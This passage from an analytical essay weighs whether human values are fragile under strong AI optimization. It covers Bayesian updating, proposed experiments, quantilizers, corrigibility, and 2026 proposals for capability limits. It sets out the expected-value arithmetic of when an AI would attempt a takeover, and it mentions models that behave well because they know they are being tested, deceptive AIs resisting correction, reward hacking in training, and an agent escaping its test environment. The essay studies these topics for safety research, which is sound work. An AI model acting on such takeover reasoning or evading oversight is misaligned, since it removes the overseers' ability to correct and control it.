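Carlsmith suspects that people worried about AI often treat incidents such as the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the shortage of such incidents as evidence that it is easy. He accepts that somebody might learn nothing from either kind of case and use the bad ones only as illustrations. But he argues that anyone who does learn from the bad cases should learn from the good ones too.

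A commenter on his essay defended Yudkowsky and Soares. The commenter thought they had not expected to see bad cases so early, and that these had not made them much more pessimistic because they were already very pessimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares, like the optimists, would expect an AI to behave well while it is weak, so good behaviour is not much evidence for either view.

A calculation shows how much of this is consistent. Suppose someone starts out 50 per cent confident in the restricted claim. They think a model would behave well in some new test with probability 0.8 if the claim is true, and 0.95 if human values are not fragile. These numbers are invented for illustration. The gap between them assumes that the conditions that make value fragile would also cause a few more lapses in weak systems. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim after good behaviour is

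(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

and after bad behaviour it is

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.80

Good behaviour therefore lowers confidence by 4 points, while bad behaviour raises it by 30. This difference is coherent because, before the test, this person gave bad behaviour a probability of only 12.5 per cent, the average of 20 and 5. The small drop is much more likely than the large rise, so on average they expect no change in their confidence. If they had expected bad behaviour half the time, the rise and the drop would have to be equal.

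An unrestricted version of the claim says that slightly wrong values usually cause trouble at any level of optimization. If good behaviour has a probability of only 0.2 under this version, observing it would lower confidence in the version from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. Good behaviour is therefore serious evidence against the unrestricted claim but only slight evidence against the restricted one, which makes good behaviour less improbable.

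The commenter was right about people who are already nearly certain. Someone who started at 95 per cent would drop to 94 after good behaviour or rise to 99 after bad. But Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that their list of misbehaving models looks just like what their theory predicts, "in sharp contrast" with the theory that AIs are easy to make nice. If misbehaviour is more likely on their theory, good behaviour must be more likely on the rival one. Carlsmith's complaint applies to anyone who uses the list this way but gives good behaviour no weight. A defender could avoid the complaint by saying that good behaviour is equally likely on both views, but then the list would not support the theory either.

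Small updates also add up. With the same numbers, one bad result carries as much weight as about eight good ones. If more than about 11 per cent of a long series of independent tests went badly, the evidence as a whole would favour the restricted claim, and if fewer did, it would count against it. A million pleasant conversations with one chatbot all depend on the same training, so they are closer to one test of that training than to a million independent tests. New models, new kinds of work and new powers supply more independent evidence.

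Yudkowsky had already answered a more general version of the charge in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue from March 2024. In the dialogue, a spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with new investors' money, boasts that everyone who invested got back 144 per cent of their money after two years, and calls it unscientific to predict anything else. An epistemologist answers that nobody has observed whether the fund manager is honest. Honesty and fraud are both theories about why investors were paid, and a fraudster would also pay early investors to attract more.

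The spokesperson then objects that the theory of fraud is unfalsifiable because it gives no date for the collapse. The epistemologist replies that being easy to refute is convenient, but isn't the only virtue a theory can have. If you say that a coin always lands heads and I say it is fair, one flip has an even chance of refuting you and no chance of refuting me, but that is no reason to assume that every coin on the street always lands heads.

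This is correct, and it shows that a theory isn't wrong just because it is harder to refute than its rival. But the example also supports the critics in one respect. Each head doubles the odds that the coin always lands heads rather than being fair. Someone who began by giving odds of a million to one against this should think it about as likely as not after 20 heads in a row. No flip could refute the theory that the coin is fair, but a long run of heads would make it hard to believe. Similarly, good behaviour makes a theory that merely permits it less likely relative to one that strongly predicts it.

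In both the cookie and Ponzi scheme analogies, a friendly act could have an innocent or a sinister cause. We reach opposite verdicts because we know that very few colleagues are poisoners, whereas funds that promise steady returns of 20 per cent a year have often turned out to be frauds. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he writes that judging the fund requires knowing which kinds of financial scheme are common. We have no comparable record of powerful AIs with slightly wrong values, so we can't get a starting probability from either analogy.

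### A request for a prediction

In the discussion under his 2023 essay, Barnett asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection or judgement that humans can do but that models, if they lacked some deep grasp of human values, would still be unable to do by, say, 2028.

Soares doubted the request fit their disagreement. Barnett had assumed that ordinary people can pick out concepts that would be safe to optimize very hard. Soares thought they can't, at least not directly or in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligence. He thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by describing a process for finding out what is worth wanting.

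Soares offered a prediction about the next models able to handle images as well as text. He imagined training them only on data from before 1990, or removing everything that his own intellectual community had influenced, and then asking them what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the models to invent indirect proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He immediately added that this would test the relevant ability only tangentially. A model that came up with the idea would show original thinking, but it might still be unsafe as a guide to what is good.

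Barnett was right to ask for a prediction with a date. However, he asked about what models know, and a defender of the restricted claim can accept that models will know everything an ordinary person knows. To address fragility, he would need to ask how bad the results become when a given system optimizes for a learned standard at a given pressure.

Soares came close to such a prediction elsewhere in the exchange. He wrote that a superintelligence that followed an AI's imperfect model of human judgement would probably produce significantly worse results than one that followed a careful human. He reasoned that small flaws in how the model represented human reflection would grow into large differences in the values it ended up with. But this prediction is about the effects of reflection, not of strong optimization.

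In the comments on the repost of Barnett and colleagues, one person offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon, or against its supposed consequences. Another replied that after advanced AI people will be either dead or immensely rich, so winnings would be worthless and the sceptic would have to pay first. They discussed a loan of $1,000, with twice that amount, adjusted for the growth of world share prices, due at the end of 2034. The borrower would gain on average only if there is more than a 50 per cent chance that money will have lost its value by then. The bet would not test value fragility, because the borrower would profit equally from a disaster and from a paradise.

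### Tests that need no superintelligence

Researchers could run better tests with existing methods. The table lists the results that would count for each side. These results would be most persuasive if both sides agreed on the numbers beforehand.

| Test | Result that supports the restricted claim | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the pressure on a learned objective, and repeat with each new generation of models | The pressure that new models apply catches up with the point where quality peaks, and quality then falls most of the way to worthless | The peak moves out faster than the pressure grows, or the fall beyond it becomes slight |
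| Search for the outcome that a model rates highest | Careful judges find the winners nearly worthless, and a harder search makes them worse | Judges still value the winners highly, however hard the search |
| Give a fixed model a wider range of actions | The same values that gave good results with few options give terrible ones with many | Results stay good or improve as the options multiply |

Many experiments have found that quality rises and then falls as the pressure on a learned objective increases. We don't know how the peak moves as both the objective and the system optimizing for it improve. Even if the peak moves to a higher pressure, quality can decline if the pressure developers apply grows faster. Suppose each generation doubles the divergence from the initial model at which quality peaks but triples the divergence that developers apply. If the first generation peaks at 20 nats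 and developers apply 5, the fourth peaks at 160 and developers apply 135. Both look safe. But the fifth peaks at 320 and developers apply 405, so quality declines. Researchers who tracked both numbers could predict the decline several generations ahead.

This test requires a measure of quality that stays reliable past the peak, where outputs are strangest and human judges are most likely to be fooled. Mathematics and computer simulations offer such measures, but these cover little of what people value. If the peak kept moving out by a safe margin, that would be good evidence against the danger from harder search, but not against the danger from new options.

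Researchers could test a model's concept of a good outcome with the kind of search that Carlsmith favours for finding maximally catlike inputs. They would have the model score descriptions of possible futures, search for the descriptions with the highest scores, and ask people who had not seen the scores to consider those descriptions carefully. A simple first test, based on Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, is whether the model gives a top score to a future that repeats one superb experience forever.

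An unrestricted search would probably find gibberish that scores highly. This would reveal a flaw in the scoring, but gibberish doesn't describe a future that anybody could bring about. Image classifiers have similar flaws, and Carlsmith notes that they can still be reliable enough for practical use. The search should therefore cover only coherent descriptions or, better, the states of a simulated world.

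Human judges might also miss what is wrong with a strange future. To avoid relying on them, researchers could train two models slightly differently, search for the outcome each rates highest, and have each model score the other's. Suppose model A gives its own top outcome 100. If it gives B's 95, the small differences in training matter little by A's standards. If it gives B's 2, value is fragile between these two models, whether or not people understand either outcome. Carlsmith's broad definition of fragility covers any two slightly different sets of values, so this is a fair test of it. Repeating the test with more powerful searches would show whether the gap grows with optimization pressure.

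The main weakness of this test is that the scores a model gives when asked may not guide its actions. A model that rates futures wisely might act on something else, and one that rates them foolishly might never try to bring about the future it scores highest. Carlsmith points out that an honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest possible action. If an AI used its concepts this way, a terrible result from direct maximization would be weak evidence of what it would do.

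Carlsmith suggests a useful refinement to the test that gives a fixed model new powers. Researchers would train a system on one range of options and then study how its choices carry over to others. For example, they might train a model to follow instructions with ten kinds of action available, then test it with a hundred, including some that would satisfy the instructions in ways nobody wants.

People already run an informal version of this test. Barnett and colleagues observe that people keep giving models new tools and that serious plots remain rare, which is some evidence against the restricted claim. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had measured how the quality of the results changed as models gained tools, since small losses could easily go unnoticed among the benefits of more capable software.

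This test also faces the King Lear problem. S.K. thinks leading models probably know when people are testing them, so a model might behave well with a large budget because it realizes the budget isn't real. A bad result would then be more informative than a good one. Testers can't offer options that nobody has invented, but they could surprise the model with powers unlike any in its training. If its choices stayed good through several such surprises, a defender of the restricted claim would need to explain why the next expansion of its powers should be different.

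## Does the restricted claim still support a forecast of catastrophe?

The restricted claim doesn't predict a catastrophe on its own. It describes what would happen if something optimized the world strongly for slightly wrong values, and leaves open whether anything ever will. A forecast therefore needs another premise, which Carlsmith calls "real-world extreme optimization": advanced agents with mature technology will in fact optimize as intensely as value fragility requires. With that premise written out, the argument is:

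1. Developers will build AIs whose values are not exactly right.
2. Strong optimization for such values would make the world nearly worthless to people.
3. Some of these AIs will gain the power to shape the world, and will optimize it strongly for their own values.
4. The future will therefore be nearly worthless.

Suppose someone is sure that AIs will have imperfect values and 70 per cent confident in the restricted claim. If they think there is a 50 per cent chance that extreme optimization will happen in the real world, they should put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 35 per cent. If they think that chance is 10 per cent, the figure falls to 7 per cent. So two people who agree about fragility could still make very different forecasts.

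### Why would an AI optimize that hard?

An AI might acquire far-reaching goals by accident, or a company might give it such goals on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would happen by accident. They think an AI with a large mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so more matter and energy would always help it a little. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to seek power, but perhaps not a sufficient one. The AI might dislike the methods required, or fear what would happen if it failed. A slight reason is enough only if the AI has almost no reason not to take over.

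Carlsmith takes the deliberate route more seriously, because customers will want AIs that pursue results persistently over months or years. But a firm that wants higher profits over the next decade has no commercial reason to want an AI that cares about every galaxy for the rest of time. And an AI that pursues profit only because someone told it to might also obey an instruction to stop.

Fragility also affects how tempting a takeover would be, as Carlsmith pointed out in his 2024 notes. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and a future that people control at b. The expected value of trying equals the chance of success, so the AI gains by trying whenever that chance is greater than b. If it values a future under human control almost as much as a takeover, with b at 0.99, it should try only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent. If that future is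 nearly worthless to it, with b at 0.01, a 2 per cent chance is enough.

This makes b depend partly on what people do. If they optimize the future strongly for human values, they may leave nothing the AI wants, but if they optimize it less strongly or credibly promise to share it, the AI has less to gain from a fight. When takeover is easy, fragility hardly matters to the AI's decision. An AI that is certain to win would gain by taking over even when b is 0.99, and this holds even for an AI with perfect values.

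### Optimizing less

One way to make the extra premise false is to build AIs that don't search for the maximum. The best-known design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at MIRI. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks them by its objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. Every action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. Even if all the disastrous actions are among those it keeps,

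chance of disaster ≤ (1 ÷ q) × chance of disaster under the base behaviour

If q is 0.01, a disaster that the base behaviour would cause once in a million decisions can happen at most once in 10,000. The bound holds however wrong the objective is, so developers don't need to know where its errors are.

At the railway junction, where a crash initially had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a quantilizer would cause a crash 1 per cent of the time with q at 0.01 and 0.03 per cent of the time with q at one third. Both settings would give people an average value of about 0.9, the best available, compared with 0.67 for no optimization. A crash would become certain only with q at 1 in 10,000.

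Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was before selection. Choosing the best of 100 answers is therefore about as mild as using a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

The bound applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. The junction is an easy case because the best outcome happens a third of the time under the base behaviour. If the base behaviour would produce a cure for some disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would produce it at most once in 10 million. Anyone who wanted a better chance of the cure would have to lower q, which weakens the protection, or find a better base distribution.

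Small risks also add up. If each of 10,000 separate decisions carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 per cent. A quantilizer that multiplied each risk by 100 would raise that chance to 63 per cent.

A company may find it hard to keep the milder setting if its rivals don't. When scores follow a bell curve, the best 1 per cent of actions average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best 0.01 per cent average 4.0. Moving from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.01 per cent therefore improves the average score considerably, but it makes the guarantee 100 times weaker. Customers see the improvement at once, but the added risk may not show for years.

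A more basic difficulty is Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a superintelligence's ordinary choices would be extreme. A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. Records of what people do show roughly how often familiar actions end badly, but no such records exist for technologies nobody has used. A quantilizer choosing among those technologies would multiply an unknown risk by 100. Mild optimization is therefore a poor answer to the danger from new options, even though it works well against the danger from harder search.

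### Rules with slightly wrong concepts

Developers could also try to build AIs with no long-term goals of their own. Carlsmith borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between a sovereign AI, which people would trust to shape the whole future without correction, and a corrigible one, which has imperfect values but accepts correction and shutdown. Value fragility is a reason to think that a sovereign AI's values must be exactly right, but Carlsmith doubts that a corrigible AI's values must be.

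The AI he has in mind judges actions more than outcomes. It rejects any option that would break an instruction or involve a lie. It would refuse to lie today even if that meant it would tell five lies tomorrow, because it isn't trying to minimize the number of lies, even its own.

In Carlsmith's comparison, this is like recognizing a cat rather than searching for the most catlike image, so a concept that differs from ours in places may be good enough.

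Carlsmith imagines two AIs that behave identically in training. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that agrees with honesty in every training case. Suppose caring about honesty is part of what keeps the first AI from seizing power. The second AI will be safe too, as long as the two concepts also agree in the real situations where a lie would bring it power. They can disagree about any number of situations that never arise. Human concepts also differ in this way. Carlsmith's Bob and Sally disagree about some bizarre hypothetical cases but agree about nearly all everyday ones. Someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation has some extra reason to worry about Bob, but no strong reason to expect him to lie.

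Carlsmith says he has seen underdeveloped arguments that the best future by slightly wrong values would be worthless, but no similar argument that corrigibility is fragile. Such an argument would have to show that a change in an AI's rules for choosing, too slight to affect its behaviour in training, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. It would also have to be consistent with how often present models carry good behaviour over to new situations. Even if an AI did look for the most schmonest action available, that action might be odd without being an attempt to take over the world. An AI with a goal about the long-term future would have more reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any such goal.

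The usual reply is called the nearest unblocked neighbour. If an AI strongly wants some result and its rules forbid one harmful way of getting it, the AI will look for the most similar way that the rules permit. If it won't lie, it may mislead people with true statements. If its rules forbid that too, it may build another AI that has no such rule. Developers can keep adding rules, but the AI is searching for methods they haven't forbidden.

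This reply makes the filter a target for optimization again. In Khattar and colleagues' tests of a robot arm, for example, more unsafe movements got past the safety filter when there were more candidates. Carlsmith accepts in a footnote that small errors in a rule are dangerous if the rule has to hold back a separate drive towards some outcome. He hopes instead for an AI that pursues outcomes only because its instructions call for them. If such an AI stopped understanding its instructions in a strange situation, it would also stop pursuing the outcome, and would become useless rather than dangerous.

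Whether training can produce such an AI is an open question. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects developers to train mostly for results, so that the AI's main reasoning would aim at outcomes and its scruples would be added on top, in conflict with that reasoning. Carlsmith sees no easy way to decide how much weight the scruples should have. If they have too little, the AI will override them for a large enough gain. If they are absolute, the AI might do nothing useful, because some sentence it writes could turn out to be a lie.

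Carlsmith relies on limiting what an AI can do as well as what it wants. An AI with thousands of easy ways to take over will probably find one its rules allow, but an AI with two or three difficult ways may not. He is therefore fairly hopeful about moderately capable systems, which he wants to use for research on making later ones safe, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligence with alien motives to reject every chance to seize power. Corrigibility therefore weakens the forecast more for the systems developers will build next than for the systems the forecast is about.

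### Correcting the errors in time

Katja Grace questioned the extra premise in 2019, observing that the argument from fragility tends to assume an AI that takes over quickly and keeps its first values forever. If AIs instead become a growing part of the world's systems, and people can keep modifying and replacing them, the outcome depends on how fast people correct errors in the AIs' values compared with how fast AI influence grows.

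A rough model shows what is at stake in this race. Suppose that the share of important decisions in AI hands keeps doubling until it reaches 100 per cent, that the error in the AIs' values keeps halving, and that correction ends when people no longer hold any power. Then

final error = starting error × (starting share)^(doubling time of influence ÷ halving time of error)

If AIs start with 1 per cent of decisions and that share doubles every year, people have about six and a half years before AIs make all of them. A tenth of the error will remain by then if it halves every two years, and one part in 10,000 if it halves every six months.

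Some error always remains, so how good the result is depends on how fragile human values are. Grace suspected that an AI with small remaining errors would produce a future that we would recognize as wonderful, though not the best imaginable. If errors below some threshold are tolerable, people can succeed by getting below it in time. If any error is ruinous under strong optimization, correction helps only if it continues indefinitely or if nobody ever optimizes that strongly.

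Correction also depends on people noticing the errors. Under the restricted claim, slightly wrong values do little harm while optimization is weak, so developers might notice hardly any errors in an AI with few options. Errors that appear when the AI searches harder may show up early enough to correct, but errors that depend on options it doesn't yet have may not.

A commenter on Grace's essay argued that correction would fail altogether against an AI that was deceiving its developers. Training would no longer push its values towards the developers', so there would be no reason to expect the AI's values to be only slightly wrong, and the AI might interfere with attempts to change it. This is a serious objection to relying on correction, but it does not support the claim about small errors. Like MIRI's point about caring, it concerns an AI whose values could be wrong by any amount.

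### Many AIs instead of one

Most discussions of value fragility imagine a single AI in control. Many people find the forecast less convincing if power is spread among many AIs with different values. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but has not found a strong argument for it. In *An even deeper atheism*, he asks how much better off people would be in a world shared among AIs that maximize staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies than in a world full of paperclips.

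A simple calculation supports his doubt. Suppose 100 AIs divide the future equally, and each makes its part worth 1 per cent of what it could be by human standards. The whole is then worth 1 per cent. If one of the 100 has exactly the right values, the total rises to about 2 per cent. Giving everything to one of those 100 AIs at random would have the same expected value, but with a 1 per cent chance of a perfect future and a 99 per cent chance of a nearly worthless one. Dividing power makes the small gain certain, which is better for people who would be satisfied with a hundredth of the universe but makes no difference to those who want the highest expected value.

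People might also get no share at all. Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to make bargains with one another and to leave out anyone too weak to offer or threaten anything. Carlsmith agrees with the general point that agents with good values need some power, at least enough to protect themselves, but he doesn't think they need to control everything.

Competition could make the AIs optimize harder. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and the cautious one's resources grow by 9 per cent a year while the less cautious one's grow by 10. The cautious AI will have 29 per cent of the total after one century and about 1 per cent after five centuries. However, this is pressure to gather resources efficiently, and an AI could compete fiercely for resources and then use them moderately, just as some ruthless business owners become easy-going philanthropists. Laws against the most dangerous methods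 can also slow this kind of race, if somebody can enforce them.

Some values would leave room for others even if a single AI optimized for them strongly. Carlsmith counts two clear exceptions to fragility: values that mainly require the absence of something, such as suffering, and "nice" values that give some weight to what others want. If an AI's satisfaction with its own projects and with people's welfare each grew with the square root of the resources it spent on them, and it cared a tenth as much about people, it would give them 1/101 of everything, or about 1 per cent. If its satisfaction grew in direct proportion to resources, it would give them nothing. One per cent of the reachable universe would make everyone now alive extremely rich, so few would call that outcome a catastrophe, although most of what the future could have held would be lost. Carlsmith worries that kindness may itself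 be fragile, since an AI could optimize very hard for a slightly mistaken idea of what is good for people.

### One person's paradise

The argument about extremal Goodhart isn't limited to machines, and Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't apply between two people. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating a perfect experience forever or living in a convincing simulation. Yudkowsky used both as examples of futures that have lost nearly all their value. If the friends still held these views after careful thought, they would be in the same position relative to Yudkowsky as a paperclip maximizer is.

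Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. All the lines follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train you board. Beyond that, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Likewise, in everyday life, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong under almost every moral theory. Taken to extremes, one theory would lead to a universe full of drugged rats and another to a universe full of people singing hymns.

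Even two utilitarians who both want to fill the universe with pleasure could have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might regard the other's version as worthless. Egoists differ even more, because each wants good things for a different person. Carlsmith extends this reasoning until a person can't trust even their own future self, whose values may change after reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion. He says that Yudkowsky doesn't believe this, but he thinks several of Yudkowsky's assumptions lead in that direction unless something stops them.

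Convergence might stop them, because perhaps most people would arrive at similar values if they knew more and reflected longer. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If it is true, we would also have to ask whether AIs that learned from human writing would converge on the same values. Carlsmith isn't sure that the characters current chatbots display are very far from the human range.

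A commenter on the earlier essay thought population growth discredits the whole argument. If adding powerful beings with different values to the world were bad for us, population growth would be too, yet hardly anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion. This is a good objection to the unrestricted claim, but it is much weaker against the restricted one because none of the 8 billion can optimize the world strongly for their own values. They have to trade, vote and obey laws, and other people benefit from their work whatever they privately want.

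The comparison therefore gives more reason to extend the worry to humans than to reject the reasoning. Carlsmith concludes that much of the danger lies in letting any agent, human or artificial, gain unchecked power over the future. People who don't share exactly the same values have lived together partly by preventing any one of them from gaining absolute power. Someone who accepts the restricted claim should worry about who controls an obedient superintelligence nearly as much as about whether a superintelligence would obey anyone.

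The comparison also limits how fragile value can plausibly be. Carlsmith thinks very many people would, if given such power, create something far better than a universe of paperclips. If he is right, human values tolerate errors at least as large as the differences between those people's values and ours. Developers would then have to get an AI's values within that distance of ours, which may be very hard but doesn't require getting them exactly right. Anyone who says that every slight error is fatal has to accept that almost everyone else's ideal future would be worthless to them, which few people seem to believe.

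### Staying below the danger level

If slightly wrong values become ruinous only past some level of optimization, people could decide not to go past it. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed something similar. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would loosen them as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

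Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. They argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The same competitive pressure makes mild optimization hard to sustain. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The proposal doesn't specify where the limit should start, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

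The measure they suggest is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a better predictor would score lower. Companies usually quote its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss. A week earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) had argued that developers should use this number to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. He also published the company's figures, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarizes. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

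These markers are more definite than any that defenders of value fragility have offered. But they show where new abilities are likely to appear, and Pachocki doesn't present them as the point where imperfect values become catastrophic.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to the Japanese summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the first is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that loss measures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's models show the same problem:

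| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Companies calculate loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not the loss figures. According to oaoage, Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

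Kaplan's objections are especially serious for anyone who supports limits because of value fragility. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how strongly anything is being optimized for a flawed objective. Reinforcement learning optimizes for a flawed objective whenever its rewards are imperfect, and language models learned to earn full marks for wrong answers during this kind of training. A cap on loss alone could therefore allow, or even encourage, more optimization pressure.

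Altman and Brockman's criterion for the first threshold, whether people can still monitor what models do, is better suited to the purpose. People who can see what a system is doing can stop it even if its values are slightly wrong and nobody knows where the danger begins. They could also increase optimization pressure in small steps, but that wouldn't protect them when a model gains new options. A model can go from answering questions to running a laboratory once somebody gives it the passwords, without any change in its loss or training, so a limit meant to keep AI below the danger level would have to cover access as well as ability.
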